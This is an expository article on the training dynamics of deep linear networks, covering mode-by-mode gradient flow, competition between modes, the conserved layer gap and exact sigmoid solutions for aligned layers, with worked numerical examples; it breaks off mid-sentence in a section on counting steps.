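# Learning dynamics of deep linear networks: how the layers couple, and when they can be treated as independent

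## What a deep linear network is and why its layers cannot be judged one by one

A deep linear network is a neural network without its nonlinear steps. An ordinary network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable values, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, for instance turning negative entries into zero. Without that function only the multiplications remain. A network with L weight matrices turns an input vector x into the output vector

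y = W(L) W(L−1) ⋯ W(2) W(1) x.

W(1) acts first and W(L) last, and the outputs of every matrix except the last are the values of the hidden units. L is the number of matrices. Some authors instead count the layers of units, including input and output, which gives L + 1 for the same network.

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, on which most later analyses build, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) acknowledged that depth adds no expressive power to such a network and that it will do badly on complex real-world problems. Researchers study these networks to understand how they train.

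### Training a product of matrices

Training starts from some initial weights, usually small random ones, and adjusts them until the network reproduces a set of examples, each an input x paired with a wanted output y. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Here it is the squared error, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the wanted and actual outputs, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the weights follow a smooth path described by a differential equation with a time constant τ, which is one over the step size. This limit is called gradient flow, and most exact results assume it.

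Suppose each layer has one weight and the network should learn to multiply its input by 1. With one layer, a weight that starts at 0.01 changes at a rate equal to the remaining error, 0.99 (in units of 1/τ). With two layers and both weights at 0.01, each weight changes at a rate equal to the error times the other weight, which is about 0.01. With three layers, the rate is about 0.0001. The deeper network therefore hardly changes at first. As each weight grows, it speeds up the others, and once the product of the weights is large enough, the rest of the learning happens fast. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle: the size of each layer scales the rate at which the other layers change. A one-layer model has no such feedback and learns fastest at the start.

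People study this network because, although it is linear in its input, it is nonlinear in its weights. Saxe and colleagues found long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the error, which simulations of nonlinear networks also show. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list other behaviours that remain without the nonlinearities, including a loss surface full of saddle points (places that are flat without being a minimum), oscillations when the steps are too large, and a strong dependence on the initial weights. They compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that physicists can solve completely and that give them intuition about systems they cannot solve. The exact analysis is older than the current interest in deep learning, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces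 it to a 1998 solution by Fukumizu.

Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, report that hyperparameters derived mathematically for deep linear models also worked well for their highly nonlinear counterparts in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. They also describe work in which deep linear networks reproduce patterns in how children learn concepts, such as learning broad categories before fine ones.

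Researchers disagree about how closely deep linear networks resemble nonlinear ones. Nam and colleagues want researchers to prioritize the dynamics of layered structure over activation functions "until its limits are fully explored". Simon and colleagues treat the linear network as one of several solvable cases and consider models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights an open problem. Saxe and colleagues' solutions tracked a nonlinear network on one task, but they warned from the start that this agreement probably depended on the problem.

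### Whitened inputs and modes

Two preparations make the equations manageable. One concerns the inputs. Whitening rescales and rotates them so that every input coordinate has an average square of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated; in other words, their correlation matrix is the identity. It is a common preprocessing step, and most of the exact solutions rest on it, as *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes; for general data the problem is much harder. Its effect on the loss is drastic. Let C be the input-output correlation matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of output i and input j, and write W for the whole product W(L)⋯W(1). With whitened inputs the loss equals

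½ ‖C − W‖² + a constant,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. All that the network can learn from the data is in C, and learning means making W equal to it.

The other preparation is the singular value decomposition. Any matrix, however complicated, does three things in turn: it rotates its input (perhaps with a reflection), stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and rotates the result. The stretching factors are the singular values, which are never negative. In two dimensions a matrix sends a circle to an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. The input singular vectors are the directions that end up along those axes, and the output singular vectors are the axes' own directions. For C this means

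C = s₁ p₁q₁^T + s₂ p₂q₂^T + …

The matrix sends the input direction q₁ to the output direction p₁, stretched by s₁, and likewise for the other pairs. Each pair of directions is a mode (some authors write "eigenmode"). The mode's singular value s is its data strength, which the network has to reproduce.

The mode strength u = p^T W q measures how much of a mode the network has learned so far. It is the component of the output along p when the input is q. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) pairs u with cross-mode terms, which measure the output along one mode's output direction when the input is another mode's input direction. If the hidden layers are wide enough, training is complete when every u has reached its s and every cross-mode term is zero.

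Theorists state their predictions mode by mode. For example, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that gives every singular direction of a weight update the same size. Under gradient flow, the time needed to learn a mode of strength s is proportional to 1/s, so the strongest modes finish first. Under the simplified Muon, the time grows with the square root of s, so the strongest modes finish last. The analysis covers two weight matrices, whitened inputs and vanishingly small initial weights.

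### The same layers in three different networks

The singular values of a single weight matrix are not enough to determine what that layer contributes to a deep network, as an example with two layers shows. Let W(2) stretch the first coordinate by 3 and leave the second unchanged, so that its singular values are 3 and 1. Let W(1) do the same and then rotate the result by an angle θ. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the singular values of W(1) are 3 and 1 for every θ.

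If θ is zero, the layers are aligned: the output singular vectors of W(1) are the input singular vectors of W(2). The direction that the first layer stretches by 3 is then stretched by 3 again, and the product has singular values 9 and 1. At 90 degrees the direction that the first layer stretches most is the one that the second stretches least. Every direction gets one factor of 3 and one factor of 1, and the product has singular values 3 and 3. In between, for angles up to 90 degrees, they are

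√(9 + 16 cos²θ) ± 4 cos θ,

which gives 6.95 and 1.29 at 45 degrees.

Suppose the data contain two modes, of strength 9 and 1, along the two coordinate axes. The table gives the state of the three networks, with the constant term left out of the loss.

| Angle | Singular values of each layer | Singular values of the product | Mode strengths u | Size of cross-mode terms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
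| 0° | 3 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 3 and 1 | 6.95 and 1.29 | 6.36 and 0.71 | 2.12 | 8.0 |
| 90° | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 | 50 |

The first network has finished learning, while the last has learned neither mode because it sends each mode's input to the other's output. Yet inspecting the layers one by one gives the same result for all three networks. At 45 degrees, even the singular values of the whole product are a little misleading, because they differ from the mode strengths. They match the mode strengths only when the network's singular directions match those of the data, which is why the full definition of alignment also requires the two ends of the network to match the data's modes.

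Training differs across the three networks as much as the loss does. Under gradient flow, each layer changes at a rate equal to the remaining error multiplied by the transposes of all the other layers. W(2) is the same matrix in all three networks, but at 0 degrees it does not change, because no error remains, while at 90 degrees one of its entries starts to move at a speed of 27/τ.

The singular values of the layers still constrain those of their product. Whatever the angle, the product's two singular values multiply to 9, and the larger one lies between 3 and 9. But this range widens quickly with depth. The product of ten such layers has singular values 59,049 and 1 if all the layers are aligned, and 243 and 243 if there is a 90-degree rotation between each layer and the next. The difficulty arises because the singular value decomposition, though convenient for one matrix, "does not extend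 well to matrix products", as Wendin and Altafini (2025) write in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

Their survey also describes the converse problem. Inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next changes both layers but not the function the network computes. For example, if W(1) is multiplied by 10 and W(2) is divided by 10, the singular values become 30 and 10 in W(1) and 0.3 and 0.1 in W(2). The two versions of the network train differently because each layer's speed depends on the size of the other. The rescaled layers are unbalanced, meaning that their layer gap, the matrix W(l+1)^T W(l+1) − W(l) W(l)^T, is not zero. Predicting how a network trains therefore requires its layer matrices together, because neither the function it computes nor a list of its layers' singular values is enough.

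The angle between two layers also changes during training, because the singular vectors generally move along with the singular values. This is one reason why *Compressive Sensing* (2026) calls fully connected linear networks more complicated than networks with diagonal weight matrices, where only the singular values can change. In some settings, this movement helps align the layers. Martin, Bach and Biroli show in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) that in very wide two-layer networks with small initial weights, the singular directions align while the loss is still at its initial value, so the alignment does not have to be built into the initial weights.

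### Three things called independence

Because the layers are so strongly coupled, every tractable theory has to remove some dependence, and papers use the word "independent" for three different ways of doing this.

Modes are independent when the strength of each one changes according to its own equation, unaffected by the other modes. Layers are independent when each weight matrix is drawn separately at random, as in an ordinary random initialization. For large matrices, this makes it possible to calculate the product's singular values from those of the single layers, using a property called freeness. Path inputs are independent in the simplified network of *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015), where every path from an input unit through one unit per layer to the output receives its own random input.

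None of these implies another, and the first two tend to conflict. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) gives the usual conditions for independent modes: whitened inputs, aligned layers and balanced layers. (In the derivation by Saxe and colleagues, whitening and alignment already separate the modes, and balance then reduces each mode to an equation in u alone.) Aligned layers are not independent as matrices, because the output directions of one fix the input directions of the next. In the rotation example, the squared singular values of the product sum to 82 when the layers are aligned, but their sum would average 50 if all angles θ were equally likely. Anyone who still treats the layers as independent random matrices after they have aligned will therefore underestimate how strongly they reinforce one another. The two ideas are easy to confuse because Saxe and colleagues use both in the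 same work, independent modes to solve the training equations and products of independent Gaussian matrices to examine random initial weights.

Choromanska and colleagues made a different kind of assumption, about a network of rectified linear units, which turn negative values into zero. They treated the inputs and the on-off states of the paths as random, not the weights. In a real network, all paths that begin at the same input unit carry the same input value. Their model instead draws a separate random value for each path, and they acknowledged that it leaves out strong dependencies present in real networks.

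## Writing the training equations mode by mode

A network with two weight matrices is the smallest in which one layer's training depends on another layer. Saxe and colleagues wrote gradient flow for this network in terms of the data's modes. Each equation has one part that makes the two layers strengthen each other and another that makes the modes interfere.

### From single updates to a differential equation

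Suppose the network sees one example, an input x with a wanted output y. Its hidden units take the values h = W(1)x, and its error is e = y − W(2)h. Gradient descent with step size λ then changes the weights by

ΔW(1) = λ W(2)^T e x^T

ΔW(2) = λ e h^T.

The change in each weight of W(2) is the error at its output times the value of its hidden unit. The change in W(1) has the same form, with W(2)^T e in place of the error e and the input in place of the hidden units. Each matrix therefore appears in the other's update, W(2) directly and W(1) through the hidden values h.

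Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, spelled out how these updates turn into a flow. If λ is small, the weights hardly move during one pass through the N examples. All N updates then use nearly the same weights, and their sum is Nλ times an average over the examples. The average of yx^T is the input-output correlation matrix C, and for whitened inputs the average of xx^T is the identity. The result is

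τ dW(1)/dt = W(2)^T (C − W(2)W(1))

τ dW(2)/dt = (C − W(2)W(1)) W(1)^T,

with time counted in passes and τ = 1/(Nλ). The approximation needs λ to be much smaller than 1/(N s₁), where s₁ is the largest data strength. With 1,000 examples and s₁ = 3, that means far below 1/3000. Anyone comparing formulas should know that the original paper by Saxe and colleagues sums the correlations over the examples instead of averaging them. Its data strengths are therefore N times larger, its τ is 1/λ, and the predicted learning times are the same.

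### Changing to the data's modes

Let P be the matrix whose columns are the modes' output directions p₁, p₂, …, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the input directions q₁, q₂, …, and let S have the data strengths on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C = P S Q^T. (If there are more input or output directions than modes, extra perpendicular directions of strength zero fill up P and Q.) Now describe the two layers by

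A = W(1) Q and B = P^T W(2).

P and Q are orthogonal, which means that PP^T and QQ^T are both the identity. Multiplying the first flow equation by Q on the right, and the second by P^T on the left, gives

τ dA/dt = B^T (S − BA)

τ dB/dt = (S − BA) A^T.

The equations have the same form as before, but a diagonal matrix replaces C, so the data no longer mix the modes. Any remaining mixing comes from the weights.

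The order of these steps matters in general, as Saxe and colleagues point out. They took the gradient first and changed variables afterwards. If we write a weight w as 10v and run gradient descent on v, w moves 100 times as fast as it would under gradient descent on w. P and Q only rotate and reflect, so changing variables with them doesn't alter the dynamics. But whitening stretches the inputs, so a network trained on whitened inputs follows a different path from one trained on the raw inputs. For raw inputs with correlation matrix R, the error in the flow equations is C − W(2)W(1)R, and R generally mixes the modes even when the weights do not.

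Column i of A is the vector aᵢ = W(1)qᵢ, which lists the values of the hidden units when the input is qᵢ. Row i of B, written as a column, is bᵢ = W(2)^T pᵢ, which lists how strongly each hidden unit drives the output along pᵢ. Every aᵢ and bⱼ has one entry per hidden unit, so we can take the dot product of any pair. The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is the mode strength uᵢ, and aᵢ·bⱼ for i ≠ j is a cross-mode term.

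In these vectors the flow reads

τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

τ dbᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) aᵢ − Σ (bᵢ·aⱼ) aⱼ,

where both sums run over all modes j other than i.

### Cooperation and competition

Both equations describe gradient descent on a single quantity, which Saxe and colleagues call the energy. Apart from a constant it is the loss:

E = ½ Σ (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)² + ½ Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ)².

The first sum runs over the modes and measures how far each mode strength is from its data strength. The second runs over all ordered pairs of different modes and measures the cross-mode terms.

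The first part of each equation is the cooperative term. While a mode is still too weak, this term moves aᵢ in the direction of bᵢ, and bᵢ in the direction of aᵢ, at a speed proportional to the remaining error. Both vectors therefore grow longer and turn towards each other. At the start of training, the weights are so small that all products of them are negligible next to sᵢ, and the equations reduce to τ daᵢ/dt = sᵢbᵢ and τ dbᵢ/dt = sᵢaᵢ. Adding and subtracting these shows that aᵢ + bᵢ grows as e^(sᵢt/τ) and aᵢ − bᵢ shrinks as e^(−sᵢt/τ), so the part the two vectors have in common soon dominates, whatever their initial values.

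This paired growth also appears early in training in networks with smooth nonlinearities. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, followed the weights into and out of each hidden unit, starting from small weights and holding all other layers fixed. They found the same growing and shrinking exponentials, with a cross-layer correlation matrix in place of C. With linear units, their equations become those of Saxe and colleagues.

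The second part of each equation is the competitive term. It subtracts from aᵢ a multiple of every other mode's bⱼ, in proportion to the overlap between aᵢ and bⱼ. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a repulsion between modes, but the term acts to remove the overlap, so it pulls the vectors together when the overlap is negative and vanishes when they are perpendicular. This competition exists because the modes share hidden units. A one-layer network has no such term, and its flow in mode coordinates is τ dB/dt = S − B, so each entry changes independently.

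An example with two hidden units and data strengths 3 and 1 shows how strong the effect can be. Let a and b be equal within each mode. Mode 1 has both vectors at (1.7, 0), so it uses only the first hidden unit, and its strength is 2.89, close to the data strength of 3. Mode 2 has just begun to grow. Its vectors are both (0.3, 0.2), so its strength is 0.13 and its remaining error is 0.87. The overlap between the modes is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51. The table gives the rates of change in units of 1/τ.

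| Mode | Cooperative term | Competitive term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.187, 0) | (−0.153, −0.102) | (0.034, −0.102) |
| 2 | (0.261, 0.174) | (−0.867, 0) | (−0.606, 0.174) |

Without mode 1, mode 2 would grow on both hidden units. With mode 1 present, mode 2 shrinks on the first unit more than twice as fast as it would have grown there, and its strength falls at a rate of 0.29, even though its target strength is 1. This shrinkage lowers the loss because any mode 2 component on the first hidden unit makes the input q₂ produce an unwanted output along p₁. At the moment shown, the energy is 0.64, of which the cross-mode terms contribute 0.26. Removing mode 2 from the first hidden unit entirely would reduce the mode's strength to 0.04 but still lower the energy to 0.47.

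Under these equations, u₂ drops to 0.096 after about 0.27τ and returns to 0.13 after about 0.61τ. It reaches half its data strength at 1.59τ, compared with 0.95τ for a mode that starts in the same place with no competitor. The later part of its curve is the same as that of a mode that started at (0, 0.2), the part of its starting vector perpendicular to mode 1. Because of the competition, the rest of that vector doesn't contribute to the later growth. If all overlaps are zero from the start, they stay zero and each mode follows its own equation, which has a closed-form solution.

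### Any number of layers

For a network with L weight matrices, let W be the whole product and E = C − W the error matrix (from here on E no longer stands for the energy). A small change D in layer l changes the product by

W(L)⋯W(l+1) D W(l−1)⋯W(1).

Working out how much this changes the loss, and moving the other matrices away from D, gives the gradient. The flow is

τ dW(l)/dt = (W(L)⋯W(l+1))^T E (W(l−1)⋯W(1))^T,

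that is, the transposed product of the layers above, times the error, times the transposed product of the layers below. For the last layer the product above is the identity, and for the first layer the product below is.

The change to mode coordinates works as before, because it affects only the two ends. With three weight matrices, let aᵢ = W(1)qᵢ and bᵢ = W(3)^T pᵢ. The mode strength becomes uᵢ = bᵢ^T W(2) aᵢ, so the middle matrix now stands between the two vectors. Its own equation is

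τ dW(2)/dt = Σ (sᵢ − uᵢ) bᵢaᵢ^T − Σ (bⱼ^T W(2) aᵢ) bⱼaᵢ^T,

where the second sum again runs over pairs of different modes. The first sum makes W(2) better at carrying aᵢ to bᵢ, while the second removes whatever it carries from aᵢ to the wrong bⱼ. Cooperation now involves three factors, and a mode whose vectors a and b are well developed still cannot grow if the middle layer does not connect them.

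### The layer gap stays constant

Although the weights change together under gradient flow, the layer gap between neighbouring layers, W(l+1)^T W(l+1) − W(l)W(l)^T, keeps its initial value throughout training.

Multiply the flow equation for W(l) by W(l)^T on the right. This adds W(l) to the product of the layers below, and the result is

(W(L)⋯W(l+1))^T E (W(l)⋯W(1))^T.

Then multiply the equation for W(l+1) by W(l+1)^T on the left. This adds W(l+1) to the product of the layers above, and the result is the same expression. Therefore

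W(l+1)^T dW(l+1)/dt = dW(l)/dt W(l)^T.

Adding each side to its own transpose turns the left side into the rate of change of W(l+1)^T W(l+1) and the right side into the rate of change of W(l)W(l)^T. The two rates are equal, so the difference between these two products is constant.

The proof does not depend on the form of E, so the law holds for any loss function, as Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan (2019) state in *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets*. *Noether* (2021) credits Arora and colleagues with the first proof for fully linear networks, in 2018. Saxe and colleagues had found a special case in 2013. When the modes are independent, a² − b² is constant, where a and b are the sizes of a mode in any two layers. They traced this to a symmetry: the loss is unchanged if a is multiplied by some factor and b is divided by the same factor. The gradient is perpendicular to directions in which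 the loss stays the same, so gradient flow cannot rescale the layers in this way. Under the full law, the gap at a hidden layer of 100 units has 5,050 distinct entries, and each is conserved.

A network with one weight per layer and a data strength of 3 starts from a = 0.1 and b = 1, so the gap b² − a² is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. At the end of training, ab = 3 and the gap is still 0.99, which gives a = 1.60 and b = 1.88. The ratio b/a has fallen from 10 to 1.18 because both weights grew while the gap stayed the same. Basu and colleagues argue that the ratio goes all the way to 1 for aligned layers, but their own conservation law rules this out unless the gap is zero.

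Balanced layers, whose gap is zero, stay balanced. They also allow a considerable simplification, because the product W then has an equation of its own. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, give it for any depth, and for two layers and whitened inputs it reads

τ dW/dt = (WW^T)^(1/2) (C − W) + (C − W) (W^T W)^(1/2).

The separate layers no longer appear in the training equation, so two balanced networks that compute the same function at the start keep computing the same function throughout training. This is not generally true of unbalanced networks.

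Modes can still compete when the layers are balanced. In the example with two hidden units, a equals b in each mode, so the layers are exactly balanced, yet mode 2 loses most of its early progress. Balance makes the singular directions of neighbouring layers match, but it does not align the network's input and output directions with the data.

How far the law applies to real training depends on the training method. In ordinary gradient descent with step size η, the terms of order η cancel and each step changes the gap by an amount of order η², so the gap drifts slowly if the steps are small. Weight decay adds −λW(l) to each layer's equation, where λ is the decay strength. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that with τ = 1 the gap then shrinks as e^(−2λt), so every unbalanced network approaches balance as training continues. For momentum methods, *Noether*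 finds a relation between the weights and their accelerations that cannot be written as a conserved quantity, and balance holds only approximately.

Nonlinearities weaken the conservation law but don't remove it. According to *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018), the full matrix law holds for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them, regardless of the rest of the network. With rectified linear units between the layers, only the difference between the squared norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant.

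### Where two-layer training ends

The conservation law also helps to show that training converges. The loss never increases under gradient flow, which keeps the product W bounded if the input correlation matrix is invertible. Because the gaps are constant, one layer cannot grow without limit while another shrinks, so every layer stays bounded. Bah and colleagues combine this with a classical theorem about gradient flows to conclude that the weights always converge to a single point where the gradient is zero.

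Such a point can have a high loss. The network there reproduces some modes at their full data strength and omits the others, and the loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the omitted modes. Wendin and Altafini give this result for any depth, if the data strengths are distinct and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. For strengths 3 and 1, the possible losses are 5 with nothing learned, 4.5 with only the weak mode, 0.5 with only the strong mode, and 0 with both.

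If the hidden layer has k units, the product W has rank at most k, so the network can carry at most k modes, and competition decides which ones. Suppose there is only one hidden unit, so each a and b is a single number, and the network has fully learned the weak mode, with a₂ = b₂ = 1. If the strong mode starts at a₁ = b₁ = ε, with ε tiny, its cooperative term is 3ε and its competitive term is −ε, so it grows at a rate of 2ε/τ and eventually displaces the weak mode. If the strong mode occupies the unit instead, a tiny weak mode has a cooperative term of ε and a competitive term of −3ε, so it dies out. In general, a new mode can displace the one in a hidden unit only if its data strength is greater.

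The only stable end point is therefore the one with the k strongest modes,

W = s₁ p₁q₁^T + … + s_k p_kq_k^T,

which is the closest matrix to C among all matrices of rank at most k. If k is at least the number of modes, W equals C. For inputs that are not whitened, Bah and colleagues show that a similar result holds, but the relevant modes are those of C R^(−1/2) rather than C, and the final W is the best approximation of that matrix multiplied by R^(−1/2).

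Bah and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network reaches this best approximation from almost all initial weights. The exceptions have zero probability under any ordinary random initialization. With one weight per layer, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 is an exception because the gap is zero and both weights shrink to zero, where they stay. If b is −0.49 instead, the weights escape because a + b is positive and keeps growing until the product reaches s. For three or more weight matrices, Bah and colleagues guarantee only the best approximation of some rank, possibly lower than the widths allow, because deeper networks have flatter saddle points.

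## Solving the equations when the layers are aligned

If the layers start out aligned, the modes never compete, and the training equations can be solved exactly.

### An aligned start

Take a network with two weight matrices, and let r₁, r₂, … be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of hidden units, one for each mode. The start is aligned if both vectors of mode i, aᵢ = W(1)qᵢ and bᵢ = W(2)^T pᵢ, point along rᵢ. Each mode then has a hidden direction to itself, which may be a single unit or a pattern spread over all of them. Saxe and colleagues build such a start from the singular value decomposition of C, by setting

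W(1) = R D(1) Q^T and W(2) = P D(2) R^T,

where the columns of R are r₁, r₂, … and the diagonal matrices D(1) and D(2) contain the starting sizes.

The competitive term for aᵢ contains the dot products aᵢ·bⱼ, which are zero because rᵢ and rⱼ are perpendicular. The remaining term, (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ, points along rᵢ, so aᵢ changes length but not direction. The same is true of bᵢ. All the vectors therefore stay along their own hidden directions, and the competitive terms remain zero throughout training.

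The modes can become coupled even if every dot product aᵢ·bⱼ starts at zero. For example, if W(2) starts at zero and W(1) is random, all the dot products are zero, but the vectors a₁, a₂, … overlap. The cooperative term makes each bⱼ grow along aⱼ, which is not perpendicular to the other aᵢ, so cross-mode terms appear immediately.

The construction extends to any number of layers. Choose an orthogonal matrix R(l) for each hidden layer, let R(0) = Q and R(L) = P, and start with

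W(l) = R(l) D(l) R(l−1)^T.

In the product of all the layers, each R(l) cancels against its transpose, which leaves P D(L)⋯D(1) Q^T. The same cancellation in the flow equation makes the rate of change of W(l) equal to R(l) times a diagonal matrix times R(l−1)^T. Only the diagonal entries change, so training can be described by one number per layer per mode, whatever the widths of the hidden layers. A network with 784 inputs, 98 hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has about 97.8 million weights, but 990 numbers describe its training from an aligned start.

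Initializing the layers in alignment generally requires knowing the data's modes in advance. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) uses an exception in which C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The input and output directions of C then coincide, so the layers are aligned if each starts as the same multiple of the identity, whatever those directions are. Ordinary random weights are not aligned, and whether training brings them close to alignment is a separate question.

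### Two weight matrices

Let a and b now be the lengths of a mode's two vectors along its hidden direction. Both are positive numbers, and the flow equations reduce to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The mode strength is u = ab, and its rate of change is b da/dt + a db/dt, so

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

By the conservation law, a² − b² is constant. If the two layers start equal they stay equal, a² and b² are both u, and the equation becomes

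τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor u makes growth slow at the start, and the factor s − u stops it at the data strength. The solution from a starting strength u₀ is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. While u is small it grows as e^(2st/τ), but it is so close to zero that the loss hardly changes. u rises fastest when it reaches half the data strength. After that, the remaining error shrinks as e^(−2st/τ).

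Setting u = s/2 gives the half-learning time,

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its strength at t = 1.33, and a mode of strength 1 at t = 3.45. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 2.20/s, which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. Saxe and colleagues summarize this as a learning time proportional to 1/s. This is exact for the rise time, but holds for the half-learning time only up to a logarithmic factor. The weak mode's half-learning time is 2.6 times the strong mode's, rather than 3 times, because the strong mode has further to grow from the same starting point.

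With a single weight matrix, the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode covers the same fraction of the distance to its final value s in the same time. The half-learning time is 0.69τ for both strengths. So with whitened inputs, stronger modes are learned first because the network has more than one layer.

The formulas assume a = b. Saxe and colleagues also solved the unequal case, in which a and b move along a hyperbola, and found that the 1/s scaling still holds if a and b differ only slightly. They expect small random weights to meet this condition, because the weights into and out of a wide hidden layer form random vectors of nearly equal length.

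Because the network learns modes at different times, an output can get worse before it gets better. Suppose the correct value of an output is 0 because the strong mode contributes +1 and the weak mode −1. During training the output is u₁/3 − u₂, which rises to 0.93 at t = 2 and falls below 0.01 by t = 6. In a one-layer network the two contributions grow together, so the output stays near zero throughout. Saxe and colleagues (2018) connect this rise and fall with the false beliefs that children sometimes hold temporarily, and note that the abrupt transitions of deep networks make it more pronounced.

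The same authors had compared the sigmoid with simulations in 2013. They generated their data from a tree that splits in two at each of five levels, giving 32 end points. Each end point had its own input pattern, perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 output features. Each feature's value passes down the tree and flips with probability 0.1 at each step, so nearby end points have mostly the same feature values. In such data, the singular values are largest for distinctions between the main branches and smallest for the finest distinctions.

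Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a nonlinear network whose units applied tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. They measured the nonlinear network's mode strengths from the correlations between its inputs and outputs. For the seven modes they plotted, ranging from the strongest to the 31st, the theoretical curves with u₀ = 10⁻⁶ approximated both networks reasonably well. The simulated half-learning times differed somewhat from the predicted ones. Saxe and colleagues measured this difference over 100 random starts and attributed it to competition between modes and to the flattening of tanh.

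The agreement is partly due to the logarithm in the formula. A random start does not have a well-defined u₀ for each mode, so anyone applying the formula has to choose one. With two weight matrices, choosing a value that is off by a factor of ten shifts the half-learning time by only 1.15τ/s.

### Three or more weight matrices

Let a(l) be a mode's singular value in layer l. Under the flow it changes at a rate equal to the error s − u times the product of the mode's singular values in all the other layers. If all L values start equal, they stay equal, and each is a = u^(1/L). Every layer then changes at the rate a^(L−1)(s − u)/τ, and each unit of change in one layer alters the product by a^(L−1). The L layers together give

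τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u).

We have already solved this equation for L = 1 and L = 2. For larger L we can still integrate it, but the formula is complicated and gives t in terms of u. The table shows the results for τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001.

| L | Half-learning time, s = 3 | Half-learning time, s = 1 | Rise from 10% to 90%, s = 1 | Half-learning time for s = 1, times L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
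| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 2.01 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 15.53 | 1.80 | 62 |
| 10 | 10.49 | 31.54 | 1.02 | 315 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 8.93 | 0.13 | 893 |

A third matrix makes the wait more than twice as long and the rise slightly shorter, because depth slows a mode while it is weak and speeds it up once it is strong. The growth rate of u relative to its current size is 2(s − u)/τ with two matrices and 3u^(1/3)(s − u)/τ with three. At u = 0.001 the factor 3u^(1/3) is 0.3, so the three-matrix network grows at less than a sixth of the speed of the two-matrix network. The factor passes 2 at u = 0.30, and from then on the three-matrix network grows faster.

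The individual weights show how sudden the rise is. Early in training the three-matrix network obeys τ da/dt = s a², so 1/a falls at the constant rate s/τ. For s = 1, 1/a starts at 10 and would reach zero at t = 10, and the plateau ends shortly before then. At t = 5, a has only doubled, to 0.2, and u is 0.008.

The same calculation for any L of at least 3 gives the approximate length of the plateau:

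t ≈ τ / ((L − 2) s a₀^(L−2)),

where a₀ is the starting value in each layer. For L = 3 and a₀ = 0.1 it gives 3.33 and 10, a little above the exact 3.14 and 9.14. The plateau is proportional to 1/s at every depth, but its dependence on the starting weights changes completely. For two matrices it is a logarithm of the starting size, and for more it is a power.

This affects prediction in two ways. First, the table favours deep networks because it compares depths at the same u₀. People tend to choose the size of the weights in each layer, and then u₀ shrinks exponentially with depth. With a₀ = 0.1 in every layer and s = 1, the formula gives times of 10 for three matrices, 50 for four and 12.5 million for ten. Second, predictions for deep networks need a much more accurate estimate of the starting strength. Lowering u₀ from 0.001 to 0.0001 for a mode of strength 1 raises the half-learning time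 from 3.45 to 4.61 with two matrices, but from 9.14 to 20.7 with three.

*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves that the power law also holds without exact initial alignment, for networks with a single output and small random initial weights. If the weights start at scale a₀, the time to escape the plateau grows as ln(1/a₀) for two matrices and as a₀^(−(L−2)) for L ≥ 3 matrices.

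Watanabe and colleagues also studied the loss after the escape, for inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. If much of what the network has to learn lies along low-variance input directions, the loss then falls as a steeper power of time in deeper networks. For easier tasks, depth does not change the exponent. Depth helps on the harder tasks because all input directions contribute to a single output, so the growth of the whole product speeds up learning in every direction. Separate modes in an aligned network cannot speed each other up in this way. The comparison starts after the escape, so it leaves out the plateau, where depth slows learning the most.

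### Counting steps instead of time

In the table the network with 100 matrices learns faster than the one with three. Saxe and colleagues found that this continues without limit. For very large L the equation becomes

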